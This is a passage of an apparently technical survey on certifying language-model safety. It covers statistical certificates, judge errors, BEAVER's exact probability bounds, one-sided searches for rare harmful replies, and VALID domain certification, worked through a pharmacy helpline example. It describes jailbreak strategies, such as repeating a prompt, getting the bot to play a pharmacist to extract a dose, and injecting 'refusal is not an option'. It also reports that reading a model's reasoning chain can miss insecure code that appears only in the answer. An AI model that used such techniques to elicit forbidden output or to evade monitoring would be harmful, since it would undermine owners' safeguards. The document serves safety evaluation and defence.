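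Two things weaken these results. The text gives neither the number of calibration prompts nor δ, so readers can't recompute the limits. The same guardrail also decides which claims to redraw and scores the final replies, so an unsafe reply that it misclassifies as safe can avoid being redrawn and then be scored as safe. This favours the method over others that don't use the guardrail.

### Users who choose their own questions

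A certificate covers only the distribution of conversations that the tester sampled, and a determined user has no reason to follow it. Wang and colleagues' lower limits still hold for such a user, who can copy the sampled strategy or choose a more damaging one. But the owner can't rely on the upper limits, because the adaptive strategy raises Claude Sonnet 4's interval from 2.8–20.5% to 19.5–46.7%, and another strategy may raise it further.

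Even if a chatbot's average rate of harmful replies is low, a user can get one by repeating the same prompt. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the chance of at least one harmful reply in *k* tries as 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ, where *q* is the chance on a single try. If a question has a 0.3% chance of drawing out a dose, a user who asks it in a hundred separate conversations has a 26% chance of getting one.

Breaches that take several steps are harder to assess. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that must pass a series of milestones, and shows that the risk depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. The same reasoning applies to the helpline. Suppose a user must first get it to play a pharmacist and then to name a dose in that role, and each step works 1% of the time. With twenty attempts in total, the user succeeds about 0.2%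 of the time if every refusal sends them back to the beginning. If they can resume from the end of the first step, for instance by editing their last message, they succeed about 1.7% of the time.

The same test results can therefore support very different guarantees. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a test with four milestones and ten failed attempts at each, and ask how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if failures erase all progress, but only 10 if they erase none. Both figures assume that earlier attempts never make a step easier than it was in the test. The researchers call this the transport assumption and say that the test does not check it.

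Researchers who issue such certificates have several replies. A shorter article, also titled *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, describes Wang and colleagues' adaptive strategy as an approximation of a bad actor who steers the conversation. That is better than a fixed list of questions, but it is only one strategy, and it chooses from 100 prepared questions. Chaudhary and colleagues stress that a Lumos program is easy to change when new attacks appear, but this helps only after someone has noticed the attack. Kang and colleagues concede that new kinds of query or attack may compromise safety, and they leave certificates that adapt during use to future work.

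*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to avoid choosing a distribution by bounding the worst path through a conversation. If every reply is safe with probability at least *p*, whatever came before, then *k* replies are all safe with probability at least *pᵏ*, which shrinks quickly as the conversation gets longer. The paper gets a tighter bound by grouping conversation states into modes and finding the worst route among them. The result holds against a determined user only if the per-reply bounds cover every message the user could write within a mode.

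### Judges that make mistakes

The count of breaches is really a count of what the judge flagged. If the judge catches a share *s* of real breaches and wrongly flags a share *f* of clean conversations, the rate it reports is

$$q_{\text{measured}} = s\,q + f\,(1-q).$$

Suppose the pharmacy's judge catches 60% of doses and never raises a false alarm. A thousand conversations without a flag then bound the true rate at 0.5% instead of 0.3%. If the judge looks for "mg" and the helpline always counts in tablets, *s* is zero and a record without flags puts no bound on the true rate. False alarms raise the measured rate. If *f* is 1%, a helpline that never states a dose still has a measured rate of 1%, and more samples won't certify a lower one.

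False alarms distort high failure rates less. Even if GPT-4o wrongly flagged a fifth of harmless conversations, a measured rate of 72% for DeepSeek-R1 would imply a true rate of at least 65%. But a false alarm rate of 3% could by itself explain the 2.8% lower limit for Claude Sonnet 4. Wang and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o was wrong. They justify using it by citing earlier studies that used similar judges.

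Chaudhary and colleagues accept that certificates are sensitive to the judge's accuracy. They regard better judges as a separate research problem and let programmers swap in a new one when it becomes available. Kang and colleagues also admit that their certificates depend heavily on classifiers that may be incomplete or biased. Neither paper's response corrects certificates already computed with a poor judge.

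An owner can do better by also testing the judge. If pharmacists collect 300 replies that state a dose and the judge catches them all, the Clopper-Pearson formula gives 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of such replies. If the judge also flags none of a thousand conversations, the true rate is at most about 0.3%, with at least 90% confidence because each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Finding the 300 replies is difficult. A helpline that rarely states a dose won't produce enough of them, and examples that pharmacists write themselves may be easier for the judge to recognise than the ones the model would produce.

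## Exact bounds from the model's output probabilities

A certificate based on sampled conversations always has some chance of being wrong, because the sample may be unrepresentative. Anyone who can read a model's next-token probabilities can avoid that risk for a single prompt. They can calculate the probability of each possible reply and add up separately the probabilities of replies that obey the rule and replies that break it. There are far too many replies to check them all, but partial sums give limits that are certain to contain the true probability that the model breaks the rule.

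### The tree of possible replies

*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) arranges the possible replies to a prompt in a sampling tree. The root is the empty reply, and each branch adds one token and is labeled with the probability the model gives that token. The probability of reaching a partial reply *u*, written μ(*u*), is the product of the probabilities along its path, as it is for a whole reply.

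The next-token probabilities after a partial reply *u* add up to 1, so the probabilities of its one-token extensions add up to μ(*u*). If every reply eventually ends, which a length limit ensures, μ(*u*) is therefore the total probability of all complete replies that begin with *u*. For example, if "The" has probability 0.09 as an opening, the probabilities of all complete replies that start with "The" add up to 0.09.

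At any point in the search, the total probability of 1 has three parts. Let *C* be the probability of the complete replies that the oracle has cleared, *V* the probability of those that it has found to break the rule, and *U* the probability of everything still unresolved. The chance *P* that the model obeys the rule then satisfies

$$C \;\le\; P \;\le\; C + U = 1 - V.$$

The lower limit assumes that everything unresolved breaks the rule, the upper limit assumes that all of it complies, and neither limit has a confidence level.

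Nazeri and colleagues point out that the size of the tree depends on the vocabulary and the length of the reply, not on the number of parameters in the model. A larger model only makes each step slower, so the approach can handle models with billions of parameters, while verifiers that analyse a network's internal calculations can handle only tens of millions.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks the helpline "How many can I take?", and the owner wants to know how likely the model is to obey rule B. The owner counts the prompt as risky if the chance of compliance is certain to be below 0.9, and as safe if it is certain to be above 0.9. This example uses invented probabilities and, for brevity, treats whole phrases as single tokens.

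| Step | Item examined | Probability | Result | Limits on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty reply | 1.00 | Leads to "Please" (0.70), "Take" (0.10), "The" (0.09), "It" (0.06) and many rarer openings (0.05 in total) | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "Please" | 0.70 | Leads to two complete replies | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "Please ask our pharmacist." | 0.45 | Allowed | 0.45 to 1 |
| 4 | "Please read the leaflet." | 0.25 | Allowed | 0.70 to 1 |
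| 5 | "Take" | 0.10 | Leads to one complete reply | 0.70 to 1 |
| 6 | "Take two tablets." | 0.10 | Breaks rule B | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 7 | "The" | 0.09 | Leads to two complete replies (0.07 and 0.02) | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 8 | "The usual dose is two." | 0.07 | Breaks rule B | 0.70 to 0.83 |
| 9 | "It" | 0.06 | Leads to one complete reply | 0.70 to 0.83 |
| 10 | "It depends on the medicine." | 0.06 | Allowed | 0.76 to 0.83 |

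After step 6, the oracle has cleared replies with a total probability of 0.7 and rejected replies with a total probability of 0.1, leaving 0.2 unexplored. The chance of compliance is therefore between 0.7 and 0.9, so the prompt is still undecided. Step 8 lowers the upper limit to 0.83, which makes the prompt risky. Exploring the rest of the tree cannot change this verdict, because the model already has a 17% chance of giving a dose through the two replies found so far.

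### How BEAVER explores the tree

The example follows the procedure of BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, in its version of November 2026:

1. Start with the empty reply as the only unresolved item, with limits of 0 and 1.
2. Take the most probable unresolved item.
3. If it is a complete reply, apply the oracle. Add its probability to the lower limit if it is allowed, or subtract it from the upper limit if it is not.
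4. If it is a partial reply, run the network once and replace the item with all its one-token continuations.
5. Stop if no unresolved item has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or if the budget of network runs is used up. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order reaches the tolerance ε with fewer network runs. A partial reply is never more probable than the shorter one it extends, because each new token multiplies the probability by at most 1. Any method that starts from the root must expand every partial reply with a probability above ε before it can finish. If it skipped one, that partial reply or a shorter one leading to it would remain unresolved with a probability above ε. BEAVER works in descending order of probability and stops at ε, so it expands exactly these partial replies. With a tolerance of 0.05, the example needs five network runs,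 one each for the empty reply, "Please", "Take", "The" and "It".

A reply can start with only one partial reply of a given length, so fewer than 1/ε partial replies of that length can have a probability above ε. With 32 tokens and a tolerance of ε = 0.001, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 runs, regardless of vocabulary size.

The theorem concerns reaching the tolerance, not getting the narrowest limits. In the example, the limits are still 0.07 apart at the end because many small items add up. Wadhwa and colleagues also tried two other rules. Choosing items at random in proportion to their probability took up to 2.4 times as many runs, and favouring branches where breaches had already appeared took up to 1.7 times as many. The extra runs changed the number of risky prompts by at most two, though on one task they showed that a few more prompts were safe.

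BEAVER can save work when later words cannot undo a breach, as with rule B, because the oracle can reject "Take two" and all its continuations at once. In a toy example by Wadhwa and colleagues, a model suggests computer commands and the oracle forbids deleting files, among other things. Rejecting forbidden commands at the first word avoided three of eight network runs and lowered the upper limit from 0.91 to 0.83, which was enough to classify a previously undecided prompt as risky. The earlier version of BEAVER accepted only rules whose breaches are irreversible, but the current one can also handle rules that must be checked against the whole reply, such as the disclosure in rule A.

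A vocabulary can have 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER stores only the most probable continuations and discards the rest. It adds the discarded probability to the upper limit, as if all those replies complied, but not to the lower limit, so both limits remain sound.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, treat discarded replies differently. Their tool, LLMCHECKER, turns part of the tree into a model for a probabilistic model checker. A developer can then use a temporal logic with probabilities to check, for example, whether the chance that no dose ever appears is at least 99%. At each step, LLMCHECKER keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9, or until it reaches a maximum number, and combines the rest into one "other" state. The results are exact for this reduced process. But if each step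 keeps 90% of the probability, twenty steps may keep only 12%, and a developer who finds no dose in that part learns little about the other 88%.

### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on three tasks with 300 prompts each. They combined ordinary requests with adversarial instructions, such as telling the model that refusal is not an option, so the results don't show how the models respond to ordinary users.

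- **Email addresses.** The prompt lists five people with their addresses and then names another person. A reply breaks the rule if it contains one of 3,294 addresses from the published emails of the energy company Enron. Replies have at most 16 tokens.
- **Insecure code.** The model continues a program in C or C++ that stops just before a line known to be insecure. A reply breaks the rule if the code matches a pattern in a list of insecure constructions. Replies have at most 32 tokens.
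- **Toxicity.** The model continues a sentence chosen to provoke offensive text. A reply breaks the rule if Detoxify, a trained classifier, gives any opening part of it a toxicity score of at least 0.5. Replies again have at most 32 tokens.

A prompt is risky if the model is certain to break the rule more than 10% of the time. The table gives the number of risky, safe and undecided prompts, in that order. The last number in most model names is the number of parameters in billions.

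| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The models' ranking depends on the task. Qwen3-4B has by far the fewest risky prompts for toxicity, but its number for insecure code is close to Gemma-3-12B's.

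Many prompts remain undecided: 694 of the 1,500 results for insecure code, 313 for toxicity and 91 for email addresses. An email address is short and leaves little room for variation, so a few replies hold most of the probability. Code and ordinary sentences can continue in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance. A smaller tolerance leaves fewer prompts undecided but requires much more computation. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowered the number of undecided prompts from 176 to 99 and raised the average number of network runs from about 220 to over 6,000.

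The deployed model's settings make a larger difference. The table covers the model's full distribution at temperature 1. When Wadhwa and colleagues verified Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7 with top-p and top-k sampling, undecided prompts fell from 144 to 9 for insecure code and from 104 to 21 for toxicity. Most of the previously undecided prompts turned out to be safe, and the number of risky prompts barely changed. A pharmacy that uses fixed settings can get much more informative limits by verifying the model at those settings.

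BEAVER takes about two minutes per prompt for code and toxicity, and 3.5 seconds for email addresses. It can process 32 prompts at once, so a full set of 300 takes less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or on two for the largest model. For toxicity, the classifier that acts as the oracle takes up 73% of the time.

### Comparison with sampling

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampling method that also gives guaranteed limits. The sampling method draws complete replies at random, applies the oracle to each new one and adds its exact probability to the cleared or the forbidden total. With the same maximum budget, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky for toxicity and 1.2 times as many for insecure code. Sampling also used 4.4 times as many network runs for toxicity and 1.5 times as many for insecure code. For email addresses, the two methods gave nearly the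 same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

Sampling wastes computation because it generates every token of every reply, and a repeated reply adds no new information. Early rejection probably also explains part of BEAVER's large advantage on toxicity. When BEAVER finds a toxic opening, it subtracts the probability of every reply that starts that way, while the sampling method subtracts only the probability of the one reply it drew. The gap in verdicts is largest on toxicity, where BEAVER tests the text after every token, and almost disappears on email addresses, where it tests only complete replies.

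An owner who accepts 95% confidence may need fewer network runs than BEAVER uses. On toxicity, at most about 32% of Gemma-3-12B's output complied on average. If three in ten replies to a prompt comply, ten random replies are almost always enough to show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than nine in ten do. That takes at most 320 network runs, compared with BEAVER's average of 595 for this model. The factor of 7.6 therefore compares BEAVER with a sampling method that must also give certain bounds, rather than with the statistical intervals that most testers would use.

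BEAVER's bounds are exact only for the probabilities it receives from the server running the model, and these can vary slightly between runs. As a result, two runs with the same settings gave different verdicts for three to six of 300 prompts. *LLM-42*, which proposes a way to make a model's output repeatable, links such variation to dynamic batching, in which a server processes changing groups of requests together. The helpline may therefore compute slightly different probabilities from those BEAVER used.

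### From one prompt to a distribution

Each BEAVER result applies to one exact prompt, but a statistical certificate can use BEAVER as its test for each sampled prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a much larger set, which paired each request with 100 to 200 adversarial contexts. They computed a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the share of the whole set that BEAVER would class as risky.

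For every model, at least 42% of the email prompts are risky, with 95% confidence. For insecure code, this minimum ranges from 27% to 46% and is highest for Llama-3.3-70B. For toxicity, it is 14% for Qwen3-4B, 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and between 83% and 90% for the other three models.

These are all minimum values, because undecided prompts count as not risky. Some of those prompts may be risky, so the upper ends of the intervals are not upper limits on the share of risky prompts. A pharmacy that wanted an upper limit could count every undecided prompt as risky. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, that would raise the share in the sample from 34% to 82%, which would be sound but not very useful.

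### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether a reader can judge the answer by reading that chain. They drew 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and used BEAVER to bound the answers that could follow each chain. The models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

On toxicity, chains containing a decision to refuse rarely led to risky answers (6 of 103 for the first model and 9 of 301 for the second). But on insecure code, of the chains whose draft code passed the oracle, 11 of 49 (22%) for the first model and 80 of 164 (49%) for the second led to answers that BEAVER certified as risky. In the cases that the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, which then appeared in the answer. A reader of the chain would have missed the risk in these cases because the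 chain was incomplete, not because the model had drafted a secure solution and then abandoned it.

A safe verdict after one chain doesn't certify the prompt. For the DeepSeek model, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. An owner who wants to cover the chains as well has to sample them and accept a statistical guarantee.

### Limits on harm from one side

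Nazeri and colleagues use the same tree to find very rare harmful replies. They prove only a lower limit on the chance of harm, which is the sum of the probabilities of the harmful replies they have found. Their search uses signals from inside the network to decide which partial replies to explore next. If these signals are misleading, the search may find fewer harmful replies, but the lower limit still holds.

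In the worked example, this method might find the two replies with doses and prove that the chance of a breach is at least 17%. It doesn't add up the probabilities of allowed replies, so the true chance could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. If it finds no breaches, the lower limit is zero and the model could be perfectly safe or give a dose every time, so the method can never prove that a model is safe.

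The researchers tested three models with three to 14 billion parameters on prompts that asked for help with crimes or explosives. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling usually found no harmful reply, so its lower limit on the probability of harm was zero. The tree search usually proved that a harmful reply was possible and returned examples that a developer could use to retrain the model. But the probabilities it proved were at most about one in 750,000 and often far smaller.

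This kind of lower limit is a poor estimate of the real risk. For two of the prompts at temperature 1, between 2.5% and 10% of the sampled replies were harmful, but the proven limit was below one in 100 million because the search had found only a few of the harmful replies.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, using two models. For insecure code, it certified 12 prompts as risky with one model and 13 with the other, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. For toxicity, it certified 6 and 20, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. However, a prompt counted as risky in this comparison if the chance of a breach exceeded 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer events.

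A lower bound can be close to the true probability if a few replies account for most of the relevant probability. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a model continues a passage from its training data almost word for word. The method keeps the 20 most probable partial replies at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the final replies that are close enough to the original. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact continuation had a probability of 14%, but three nearly identical versions had a total of 36%.

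For another passage, the lower limit was about 1%, or 89% of an estimate from 10,000 samples. The search took only about as much computation as 20 samples. Memorised text suits this method because the model gives one continuation and its close variants much higher probability than the alternatives. A dose can appear in many differently worded replies, so a search of the same size could miss most of them.

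### Long replies and closed models

Replies of 16 or 32 tokens are short even for a helpline. BEAVER treats a reply that reaches the limit as complete, so a dose in the 33rd token doesn't count as a breach. The owner could impose the same limit on the real helpline, but some replies would break off mid-sentence.

Longer reply limits make it especially hard to prove that a prompt is safe. If the model gives every token of a 100-token reply a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. That is far below the tolerance of 0.001 that Wadhwa and colleagues used, so BEAVER would never get far enough to confirm that the reply is safe. A breach is easier to establish because a forbidden phrase may appear early, when the partial reply still has a high probability. For long replies, BEAVER may therefore find risky prompts but will rarely certify any as safe. Even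 in the tests with reasoning models, where answers had at most 32 tokens, it certified only one of the 301 cases in which the second model's chain contained a decision to refuse, because a refusal can take so many forms.

BEAVER also needs the model's next-token probabilities. A pharmacy can get these from a model with public weights or one it trained itself, but not from a commercial model it uses through a company's interface.

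Conversations are also an obstacle because each new user message creates a new prompt with its own tree. BEAVER can verify the reply to any conversation the owner writes down, but there are too many possible conversations to list. VALID avoids this problem by bounding replies with a reference model instead of searching a separate tree for each prompt.

### Why the oracle is a substitute

The limits are certain only with respect to the oracle's verdicts, and for some properties, such as the security of code, no perfect oracle can exist. Code security is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to every property that depends on what a program computes rather than how its text looks, provided that some programs have the property and others don't.

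Suppose, for example, that a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print a stored password. For any program *Q*, we could write a new program that runs *Q* with its output switched off and then prints the password. The new program prints the password exactly when *Q* finishes, so the checker could tell us whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so the checker can't exist.

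An oracle for code therefore has to test something simpler. Wadhwa and colleagues used 26 text patterns and 38 patterns in the structure of the code, such as copying data without checking its length. A computer can always decide whether a pattern is present, but code that matches may be harmless in context, and insecure code may not match.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to rule B, because whether a message states a dose is not a question about what a program computes. But the owner has to settle for a substitute there too, because doses can be phrased in so many ways.

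Which limit still holds for the real rule depends on the kind of mistake the oracle makes. If it never misses a dose but sometimes rejects a harmless reply, the true chance of compliance is at least as high as the lower limit, so a "safe" verdict can be trusted. If it never rejects a harmless reply but misses some doses, the upper limit and a "risky" verdict remain valid. An oracle that makes both mistakes, as most trained classifiers do, is not enough on its own to guarantee either verdict.

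The number of risky prompts also depends on the threshold for toxicity, and each count is correct for the threshold used. In an earlier experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues raised the Detoxify score that counts as toxic from 0.4 to 0.8. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the number of risky prompts fell from 243 to 201 out of 318.

A pharmacy could use two oracles for rule B. A strict one, for showing that a prompt is safe, would reject every reply that contains a number or refers to an amount, even "Open until nine". A narrow one, for showing that a prompt is risky, would reject only unmistakable doses such as "Take two tablets". The strict oracle could still miss "the same as last time", so a pharmacist would have to decide whether such replies count as doses before relying on a "safe" verdict.

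## Vetted output sets and models as a standard for learned models

Wadhwa and colleagues compute bounds for one exact prompt, so the bounds do not cover a reworded version of the question. Researchers have also tried to hold a learned model to the same standard for every prompt. The standard can be a set of replies that people have vetted, a model trained only on vetted text, or a scripted chatbot.

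*L*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the learned model answers the prompt *x* with the reply *y*, and *G*(*y*) is the probability of the same reply under a reference model trained only on vetted or in-domain text.

| Standard | Requirement | What the helpline could still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | *L*(*y* \| *x*) = 0 for every reply *y* outside the vetted set | It sends a vetted reply that doesn't fit the question |
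| Limited ratio | *L*(*y* \| *x*) is at most a fixed multiple of *G*(*y*) | It sends a reply that sounds like the vetted text but is false |
| Agreement | The reply to *x* means the same as the script's reply to *x* | It repeats the script's mistakes, or fails on questions nobody compared |

Google's Smart Reply met the membership standard with a fixed response set, and constrained decoding meets it with a grammar. Limiting the ratio of the learned model's probability for a reply to the reference model's is a softer version of membership. The two standards would coincide if the reference model gave zero probability to everything outside the vetted set, because any multiple of zero is zero. A neural reference model gives every reply some probability, so the limit can only make a forbidden reply very unlikely. Agreement is the most demanding of the three standards on the questions it covers,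 because it specifies which reply belongs to which question.

### Agreement with a script

Nobody appears to have tested whether a learned chatbot gives the same answers as a scripted one to the same questions. The nearest published comparison is *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (2024), a study of psychotherapy chatbots. It uses a rule-based chatbot as the standard and scores the others on the share of therapy topics they complete and therapeutic questions they ask. The rule-based chatbot scored 100% on topics and 98.81% on questions, and a language model prompted to follow expert-written scripts scored nearly as high on questions. These scores measure how much of the script a conversation covered, but not whether the learned model gave a particular user the answer that the script would have given.

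Software testers call the missing method differential testing. The tester runs the same input through the program and a reference implementation, then compares the results. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) suggests this for programs that apply medical rules, where nobody knows in advance what result a random input should produce. The pharmacy could send last year's questions to both the scripted helpline and a learned model, then ask a judge whether each pair of replies means the same thing.

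The learned model would often fail the comparison because its answer was better than the script's. The script answers "Can I collect my order on Sunday?" by returning to the menu, so a model that correctly gave the opening hours would fail. Requiring agreement with the script makes more sense for the few questions to which the owner wants one fixed answer. For "are you human?" this amounts to rule A, and for "How many can I take?" the model would have to refer the user to the leaflet or the pharmacist.

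### The idea's origin in copyright

The limited ratio comes from work on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. In the United States and many other countries, a plaintiff has to show both that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare the model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work, such as one trained on the same data without that work.

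A model *p* is *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt *x*, every copyrighted work *C* and every output *y*,

$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k}\,\text{safe}_C(y \mid x).$$

This strict version of the definition limits the largest ratio between the two probabilities. The number *k* is in bits, so each additional bit doubles the permitted ratio. If the safe model would reproduce a passage by chance with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰ and *k* = 20, the probability under *p* is at most 2⁻¹⁸⁰.

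The inequality holds with the same *k* for every output, long or short, so it also holds for the total probability of any set of outputs. If the safe model produces something substantially similar to *C* with probability *s*, then *p* does so with probability at most 2ᵏ*s*, however many similar versions there are.

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two parts so that each copyrighted work is in only one of them, and train a model on each part. They demonstrated this on a collection of small photographs with many copies of two images added. Each model memorised one of the two images and was not trained on the other. An algorithm then combined both models with a third trained on all the data, and the resulting model had strong protection against reproducing either image.

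The safe model reads the prompt, so a user can influence its output. If the prompt is "print the following text" followed by the whole work, the safe model will probably print it, and the definition permits *p* to do the same. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a word processor also reproduces what someone pastes into it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) raises a more serious objection by proving that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying. The definition protects against a single prompt written independently of the training data, but guarantees nothing across many prompts. Similarly, several permitted replies from the helpline can together convey a dose.

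### Atomic and domain certificates

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to chatbots that should stay on one subject. They were concerned with cases such as a user tricking a health service's chatbot into giving a plan for tax fraud.

The owner first divides all possible texts into three groups. The target domain contains the texts the chatbot is meant to produce, such as answers to medical questions. The forbidden set *F* contains off-topic text that the chatbot must be guarded against producing. The third group is other off-topic text that isn't worth guarding against, such as "The sky is blue" repeated three times. To decide whether a text belongs in *F*, Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an attacker would want it and whether it could harm anyone. A love poem is harmless, but an owner may still forbid poems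 because users who request them increase the computing bill.

A system *M* has an atomic certificate for one reply *y* if its probability stays below a limit ε_y whatever the user types:

$$M(y \mid x) \le \varepsilon_y \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

It has a domain certificate if one limit ε covers every reply in the forbidden set:

$$M(y \mid x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every } y \in F.$$

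The limit in a domain certificate is therefore the weakest of the atomic limits. Nobody can list all of *F*, so Emde and colleagues compute the certificate for a finite test set of off-topic replies. A forbidden reply outside the test set may have a weaker limit.

### The VALID algorithm

VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal) produces a system with such certificates from two models. The general model *L* writes the replies. The reference model *G*, which Emde and colleagues call the guide model, is much smaller and has learned only from in-domain text. The owner chooses a threshold *k* and a maximum number of tries *T*, and the software then handles each prompt as follows:

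1. Draw a reply *y* from *L* and count its tokens, *N*.
2. Compute *L*(*y* | *x*), the probability of the reply given the prompt, and *G*(*y*), its probability under the reference model without the prompt.
3. If log₂(*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)) is at most *kN*, send the reply.
4. Otherwise, return to step 1. After *T* rejected replies, send a refusal.

The threshold grows with the length of the reply because the ratio does. Emde and colleagues give an example in which *L* assigns each token a probability of 0.1, while *G* assigns 0.05 to each token of an in-domain reply and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic one. For a reply of *N* tokens, the ratio is then 2ᴺ if the reply is in-domain and 10ᴺ if it is off-topic. A fixed threshold of 1,000 would reject in-domain replies of ten tokens or more and accept off-topic replies of up to three. A threshold that grows by a factor between 2 and 10 with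 each token separates the two at every length.

With this procedure, every reply has the atomic certificate

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

The proof considers one particular reply *y*. If *y* fails the test in step 3, the software sends it with probability zero. If *y* passes, then *L*(*y* | *x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) *G*(*y*). The software draws *y* with probability *L*(*y* | *x*) on each try and makes at most *T* tries, so the chance of sending *y* is at most *T* · *L*(*y* | *x*), which is at most *T* · 2^(*kN*) *G*(*y*).

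### Why the bound holds for every prompt

The right-hand side of the bound doesn't depend on the prompt *x*. The reference model doesn't take the prompt as input, so no jailbreak can change *G*(*y*), and the length of the reply and the owner's settings are also fixed. An attacker can only change *L*(*y* | *x*), and making a forbidden reply more likely under *L* makes that reply fail the test.

Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the reply "The cow drinks milk" and three prompts. *L* is most likely to give this reply when the user asks it to repeat the sentence, less likely when asked what a cow drinks, and least likely when asked which animal drinks milk. If the software rejects the reply to the question about cows, it will also reject it after the instruction to repeat. To get the sentence past the test, the user needs a prompt that makes it less likely, such as the question about animals,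 but *L* will then rarely write it.

The table shows how the bound varies for a reply of 20 tokens with *k* = 3 and *T* = 1. The factor 2^(*kN*) is then 2⁶⁰.

| Average probability per token under *G* | *G*(*y*) | Bound on *M*(*y* \| *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁸ (1 in 256) | 2⁻¹⁶⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 2⁻⁵ (1 in 32) | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 2⁻³ (1 in 8) | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁻² (1 in 4) | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2²⁰, so no constraint |

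A reply to which the reference model gives a probability of 2⁻² per token always passes, because *L*(*y* | *x*) can't exceed 1 and the test would allow a value up to 2²⁰. The owner wants this for ordinary pharmacy talk. The bound equals 1 when the reference model gives 2⁻ᵏ per token, and below that probability it gets stronger with every additional token.

Short replies therefore get weak bounds. "Take two tablets" might have four tokens, counting the end marker. If the reference model gives each token a probability of 2⁻⁵, the bound is 2¹² × 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%. For 20 such tokens, the bound is less than one in a trillion.

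The owner can compute the bound for any reply with one run of the small reference model. The calculation doesn't require a prompt or the general model, so the pharmacy could check a thousand known dose instructions in minutes.

### Tests in three domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science, and medical questions. They trained each reference model from scratch.

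| Target domain | General model | Reference model | Off-topic test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible and other text |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 109 million parameters | Other newsgroup topics and the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 184 million parameters | Answers to non-medical questions |

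With the threshold set so that the software refused 10% of in-domain replies (the false rejection rate), 95% of the off-topic replies in each of the three domains had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. For the medical system, the median bound was about 24 orders of magnitude smaller than the probability that Llama 3 assigned to the same reply after an ordinary question.

The results varied more for replies that Llama 3 wrote itself. At the same false rejection rate, the median improvement was 33 orders of magnitude, but for a tenth of the replies the bound was at least eight orders of magnitude above Llama 3's own probability. The comparison is somewhat unfair to VALID, since its bound covers every prompt and Llama 3's probability is for one harmless prompt. Still, for that tenth of the replies, the certificate doesn't show that VALID improves on the unprotected model.

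A domain certificate is harder to obtain because it depends on the worst reply in the test set. For a limit of 10⁻⁵, the medical system refused about 15% of acceptable replies with a single try. Allowing five tries roughly halved the false rejection rate for thresholds above 2, while the bound grew only fivefold. If the software rejected each draw independently 15% of the time, five tries would have eliminated almost all refusals, so some questions probably lead to rejection nearly every time.

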